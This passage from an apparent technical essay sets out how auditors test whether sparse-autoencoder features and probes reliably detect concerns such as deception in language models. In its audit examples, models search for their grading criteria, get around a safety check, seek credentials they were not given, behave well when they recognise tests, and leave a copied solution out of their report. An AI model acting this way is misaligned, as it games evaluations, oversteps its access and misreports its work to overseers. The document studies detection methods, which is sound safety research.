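Counting features that affect the output has a similar problem. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) estimated that 328 features of one SAE had a meaningful effect. With a random matrix in place of the trained encoder, the count rose to 3,040, because nearly all the features became active and each still added a meaningful direction to the output. This is evidence that the count does not identify the model's own causes. The same study trained 24 SAEs on a toy model with 50 true causal directions and recovered none of them, even with a cosine cutoff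 of 0.3. This is weaker evidence, because the scoring method may be partly to blame. Recovering none is suspiciously low, since about four of every 500 random directions in the toy model's 64 dimensions would pass that cutoff for any given target.

The 25-cue example shows why such interventions can work. Adding one unit of the average direction raises every cue by 0.2, so the model may well become more deceptive even though it has no single variable for deception. Removing the feature from the model's activation on a misleading passage lowers the 16 active cues from 1 to 0.36 and pushes the other nine from 0 to −0.64, a value they never normally take. The output will probably change, but partly because the model is processing an activation unlike any it would produce itself.

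A more specific experiment could distinguish a single variable from a collection of cues. A researcher could switch off four active cues and switch on four inactive ones. The average feature's activation stays at 3.2, so if the model depends only on that feature, its behaviour should stay the same. If the behaviour changes, the model is using information that the feature leaves out. In a real model, the researcher would first have to find the cues, perhaps with a larger dictionary or the meta-SAEs of Leask and colleagues.

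Even careful causal work can support more than one explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes two research teams that studied the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms that both seemed valid. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require an explanation to refer to real parts of the model, trace a causal chain and make predictions that could turn out false. When two explanations meet these requirements, they favour simplicity and better prediction of new results. For a "deception" feature, researchers would need to write down how it should behave in situations nobody has tried yet, including some where a feature for fiction or quoted speech would behave differently.

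## Using replication evidence in a model audit

In 2025 Anthropic tested auditing methods on a language model that it had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three of four teams found the objective, using SAEs among other tools. Because Anthropic knew the objective, it could check the teams' conclusions without a second dictionary. Auditors of a model that is about to be released can't check their conclusions this way, so they need other reasons to trust a feature.

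### Audits that used SAE features

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's safety tests, describes one such audit. Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version from partway through the model's later training, then used it to compare feature activations in an early version and the final one. Several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that increased most on tests that tempted the model to misbehave. This suggested the model had become better at recognising tests, which might partly explain why it behaved well on them.

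To check this, Anthropic pushed the model's activations away from the decoder vectors of ten such features. It did the same with four vectors made without an SAE, each the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one a real scenario. On 100 test scenarios, the unmodified model never misbehaved, and more than 80% of the time it remarked that it might be in a test. Pushing away from any of the 14 vectors made these remarks less common, and for some vectors it also led to misbehaviour, in at most 8% to 9% of scenarios. Steering with ten random SAE features at the same strength had less effect on the remarks and caused no misbehaviour.

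Anthropic describes only one SAE, so we do not know whether its "fake or suspicious content" feature would appear again if the SAE were trained with another seed. The ranking of features depends on the training run, since another dictionary would have other features to rank, but the steering result does not, because pushing the model along a given direction has the same effect whichever run produced it. The four contrast vectors partly substitute for a second dictionary, although Anthropic chose some of the features because they resembled those vectors.

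Ten controls are also too few to judge a single feature. A feature no different from the controls would have a 1 in 11 chance of showing the largest effect, and lowering that chance to 1 in 20 would take 19 controls. The result is more convincing because several vectors caused misbehaviour and none of the controls did.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported using SAE features to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic flagged transcripts on which a feature for a concern such as deception was unusually active, then removed uninteresting cases, such as the model only reading about deception. In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for the criteria used to grade it. The report again describes one SAE and doesn't mention repeating the analysis on a second. It does compare some features with the output of a separate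 tool that describes activations in words, and the two sometimes disagreed. For example, when the model tried to get around a safety check, features for secrecy and policy violations were active, but the other tool described the workaround as legitimate.

Later reports rely less on SAE features. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 combines probes with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). The probes are classifiers trained on the model's activations to look for concerns chosen in advance, and the NLA translates activations into short descriptions. The white-box analysis in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 relies on an NLA. An NLA is also a trained model, so a second NLA could describe the same activation differently, and Anthropic warns that NLAs can hallucinate.

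### How many runs each claim needs

An auditor might report that a feature shows the model represents X, or that the audit found no feature for X. More training runs help in assessing both claims, but in different ways.

Take a report that no feature turned up. If a feature has reappearance probability p, the chance that it appears at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An auditor needs 9 independent runs to have a 95% chance of finding a feature that appears in each run with probability p = 0.3, and 59 runs if p = 0.05. Searching a single dictionary would miss the first feature 70% of the time and the second 95% of the time.

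An auditor who has found a feature in one run doesn't know p, the probability that it will return in another. If the feature returned in all n other runs, the 95% lower bound on p is 0.05^(1/n), the value at which this result would have only a 5% chance. The original run doesn't count towards n because the auditor chose the feature from it.

| Other runs | Lower bound on p if the feature returned in all of them | Upper bound on p if it returned in none |
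|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 8 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 19 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 59 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 95 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

Two other runs are therefore weak evidence of whether a feature is stable, even if it returns in both or in neither. With 95 other runs, as in the GPT-2 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, the estimate is precise whether the feature returns in nearly all of them or almost none. Testing many features makes small samples even less reliable. Out of 100 candidates that each return with probability p = 0.2, about four will return in two runs out of two, and an auditor who reports only those four will make them look stable.

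These figures assume that the runs are independent and that the feature has the same chance of returning in each. Shared starting weights break this assumption, and a shared data order can too. For example, a feature might return in 60% of runs under half of all possible data orders and never under the other half. Its average p would be 0.3, so it would return in at least one of nine runs about 96% of the time if each run used a different order, but only about half the time if they all used the same one.

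Even with enough runs, an auditor may report that no feature turned up because the search missed it. An auditor who recognises the right feature only 60% of the time needs 16 runs instead of 9 for p = 0.3, and this also assumes that the mistakes are independent. If the same language model labels every dictionary, it will probably make the same mistake each time, and more runs will not fix it. The auditor can test the search by training a copy of the model to show the behaviour and checking whether the same search finds a feature for it.

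The concept may also have no single feature of its own. If nine runs find no feature for X, an auditor could report that, for this layer and SAE design, a feature for X with a reappearance probability above about 0.28 is unlikely to exist. This is a much narrower claim than saying the model does not represent X.

### A feature labelled "withholding information"

In this hypothetical example, an auditor trains an SAE with 65,536 features on activations with 4,096 dimensions. One feature is active when the model answers a question but leaves out something the user needs to know, so the auditor labels it "withholding information". The table shows what the auditor could conclude from each check.

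| Check | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | The feature is unlikely to be an accident of one run | It may be an accident, or a feature that most runs have no room for |
| Activation agreement | The matched features respond to the same text | The runs share a direction but not a detector |
| Subspace comparison | The other run learned the same thing with different axes | The other run probably missed it |
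| New data | The label holds beyond the original text | The label is too broad, or the new text has too few examples |
| Intervention | The model's behaviour depends on this direction on the prompts tested | The model may not use it, or may have a backup |

The auditor decides in advance to count a decoder cosine of 0.7 or more as a match, then trains eight more SAEs with different starting weights and data orders. The closest of 65,536 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.07 with the feature. Real decoder vectors are not spread evenly, so the auditor also draws random directions that vary in the same way as the model's activations. The closest of these has a cosine of 0.31, still far below the threshold. Seven of the eight runs contain a match, six with cosines between 0.79 and 0.88 and one at 0.74. The closest feature in the eighth run has a cosine of 0.46. With matches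 in seven of eight runs, the lower bound on p is 0.53.

**Activation agreement.** The auditor runs all the encoders on the same new text. The original feature is active about 20 times per million tokens, so ten million tokens provide about 200 examples. The activations of six of the matched features correlate with the original's at 0.84 or more. The match with a cosine of 0.74 correlates at only 0.21, so it responds to different text. By both measures together, the feature has appeared in six of eight runs, and the lower bound falls to 0.40.

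**Subspace comparison.** For each of the two remaining runs, the auditor takes the eight features that are most often active alongside the original feature. In the run with the 0.46 match, the subspace spanned by their decoder vectors contains 81% of the original decoder vector's squared length. Eight random directions would contain 0.2%. As a fairer baseline, the same subspace contains at most 22% for other features from the original run. A weighted sum of the eight features' activations correlates at 0.83 with the original's on text not used to choose the weights. This run seems to have divided the feature among several others. In the other run, no such sum correlates above 0.25, so that run probably missed the feature.

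Two more SAEs, trained on a different text collection with new seeds, both contain a matching feature. Two matches are again weak evidence, so the auditor also runs the original encoder on conversations that people have labelled. The feature is active in 71% of medical answers that leave out a risk and 6% of complete medical answers, but in only 11% of financial answers that leave out a fee. The feature has replicated well, but its label is too broad, so the auditor changes it to "leaving out medical risks".

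**Intervention.** On 200 medical questions, the unmodified model leaves out an important risk in 60 answers. Removing the feature lowers this to 34. As controls, the auditor subtracts each of 99 random directions, scaled to change the activations as much as removing the feature does. With these controls, the model leaves out an important risk in 52 to 67 answers, so the feature has the largest effect of the 100, which would happen 1% of the time by chance. Removing another run's matching feature instead lowers the number to 36, so the effect does not depend on one run's exact vector.

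Random directions are a weak control, because the model may be less sensitive to them than to directions its activations normally use, so the auditor should also remove other features active on the same tokens for comparison. It also helps to push the feature both up and down at several strengths. When Anthropic studied Claude Mythos Preview searching for credentials it had not been given, pushing an "unsafe and risky code" feature up or down reduced the searching. Pushing it up made the model refuse, while pushing it down made it do the task by ordinary means. An auditor who had tested only one of these could have misunderstood what the feature did.

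After these checks, the auditor could report that the model's activations carry a signal related to leaving out medical risks, that it often appears in independent SAE runs, and that removing it reduces the behaviour. The checks don't establish that the model has a general tendency to withhold information, or that this feature accounts for all the medical cases, since 34 remain.

### A published protocol

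Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose a more general protocol for judging interpretability claims. The researcher defines the behaviour, chooses baselines such as random directions and supervised probes, and applies the method with different seeds and settings. The results are then scored on five dimensions:

- attribution faithfulness, or whether the importance a method assigns to a component matches the effect of changing it;
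- completeness, or how much of the behaviour the explanation covers;
- stability across seeds, settings and paraphrased prompts;
- causal validity, or whether the component is necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour;
- human interpretability, or whether the explanation helps people predict what the model will do.

This protocol includes several steps that the invented check left out, such as paraphrasing the medical questions to see whether the effect depends on their wording. It also gives formulas for scoring the intervention. Necessity is the share of the behaviour that disappears when the feature is removed, here 1 − 34/60, or 0.43. Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the total effect on that behaviour and a set of others. Removing the feature cut the target behaviour by 13 percentage points. If it also changed the rate of refusals by 4 points and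 the rate of factual errors by 3, specificity would be 13/20, or 0.65. This score depends heavily on which other behaviours the auditor measures.

Sufficiency makes less sense for a single feature. To measure it, the researcher keeps the component and replaces everything else with reference values, and hardly any behaviour would remain if the component were only one feature. Sufficiency is better suited to circuits, which are groups of components that work together.

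For an auditor, the protocol's main weakness is how it scores stability across seeds. It averages the similarity of whole dictionaries over all pairs of runs, and a high average can hide a feature that appears in only one run. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to separate findings that appear under every seed from those that depend on one, but their protocol sets no minimum number of runs and doesn't say how to report a search that found nothing. Auditors could fill these gaps by reporting the number of runs, what the runs had in common, the matching threshold and its null baseline, and how many runs contained each feature they rely on. If a search found nothing, they could report the smallest reappearance probability that it would probably have detected.

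### What the checks cost

Training another SAE for each seed is practical for GPT-2, but the dictionary in the Sonnet 4.5 audit had more than a million features, and training 59 dictionaries of that size would take a lot of compute. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that a full evaluation on all five dimensions could be prohibitive for large studies.

Auditors can save money by computing the language model's activations once and training several SAEs on them at the same time. The runs then share a data order unless the auditor stores the activations and shuffles them separately for each run. Storing activations for a billion tokens would take about 8 terabytes, assuming 4,096 dimensions and two bytes per number. The auditor can also choose a less demanding target, which requires fewer runs. Showing that a feature returns more often than not takes five runs if it returns in all of them, while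 showing that it returns at least 95% of the time takes 59 under the same condition.

A predictor that estimates stability from one run, such as the one Lim and colleagues developed, takes far less compute than retraining. It is most useful for a published SAE that nobody plans to retrain. Its advantage is smaller if the auditor can do another run, because each new dictionary lets the auditor check every feature in the old one at once. The predictor is also better suited to common features than rare ones, and the invented feature would have been too rare to include in Lim and colleagues' test.

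An auditor with a small budget should start by running the existing encoder on labelled conversations and doing the intervention. Running the encoder needs no new SAE, and in the invented example it exposed the most serious mistake. Training SAEs with new seeds becomes essential when the report includes a claim about the dictionary, such as that a feature is one of the model's basic units or that no feature for X exists.

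### When a probe is enough

An auditor who already knows which concept to look for and has labelled examples can often answer the question with a probe instead of a dictionary. A linear probe multiplies the activation by a vector of weights, adds an offset and uses the result to classify the text. Barez and colleagues recommend considering supervised methods like this for specific concepts, because SAEs are mainly tools for exploration.

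Probes also avoid most of the seed problem. The simplest kind subtracts the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive examples, with no random start. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, another common choice, has a single best solution, so different starting points lead to the same probe. The results can still change with the examples, so an auditor should replicate a probe on new examples, much as psychologists replicate factors in new samples of people.

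MacDiarmid and colleagues tested such a probe in 2024 on a "sleeper agent", a model trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. Barez and colleagues report that MacDiarmid's team built the probe from pairs of short prompts in which the model answered yes or no when asked whether it was doing something dangerous. None of the examples contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour, but the probe still distinguished triggered from normal inputs with an AUROC above 99%. MacDiarmid and colleagues attributed this to the two kinds of input being so far apart in activation space that many directions would separate them. An audit should therefore compare the probe's score with the scores of random directions. A hidden behaviour that developed by accident might also be harder to detect.

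A flexible probe can learn almost any labels, so probes need their own null baseline. In a control task, the researcher assigns random labels to the inputs and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. If a probe scores 92% on real labels and 61% on random ones, the 31-point difference is better evidence than the 92%.

For "withholding information", the auditor could collect pairs of complete and incomplete answers to the same questions, train a linear probe on medical pairs and test it on financial ones. If the probe works on the financial pairs, the activations carry information that distinguishes complete from incomplete answers in both fields, even if no SAE run had a feature for withholding. If it fails, the model may still encode that information in a way that a linear probe can't read or that the medical examples didn't reveal. In either case, the auditor would need an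 intervention to show that the model uses the information.

A probe can only be trained for a concern that someone thought to label, so SAEs are still useful for exploration. A probe's name can also be as misleading as a feature's. While monitoring Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found that a probe for "feeling bored" had flagged a transcript in which the model copied a reference solution and left this out of its report to the user.
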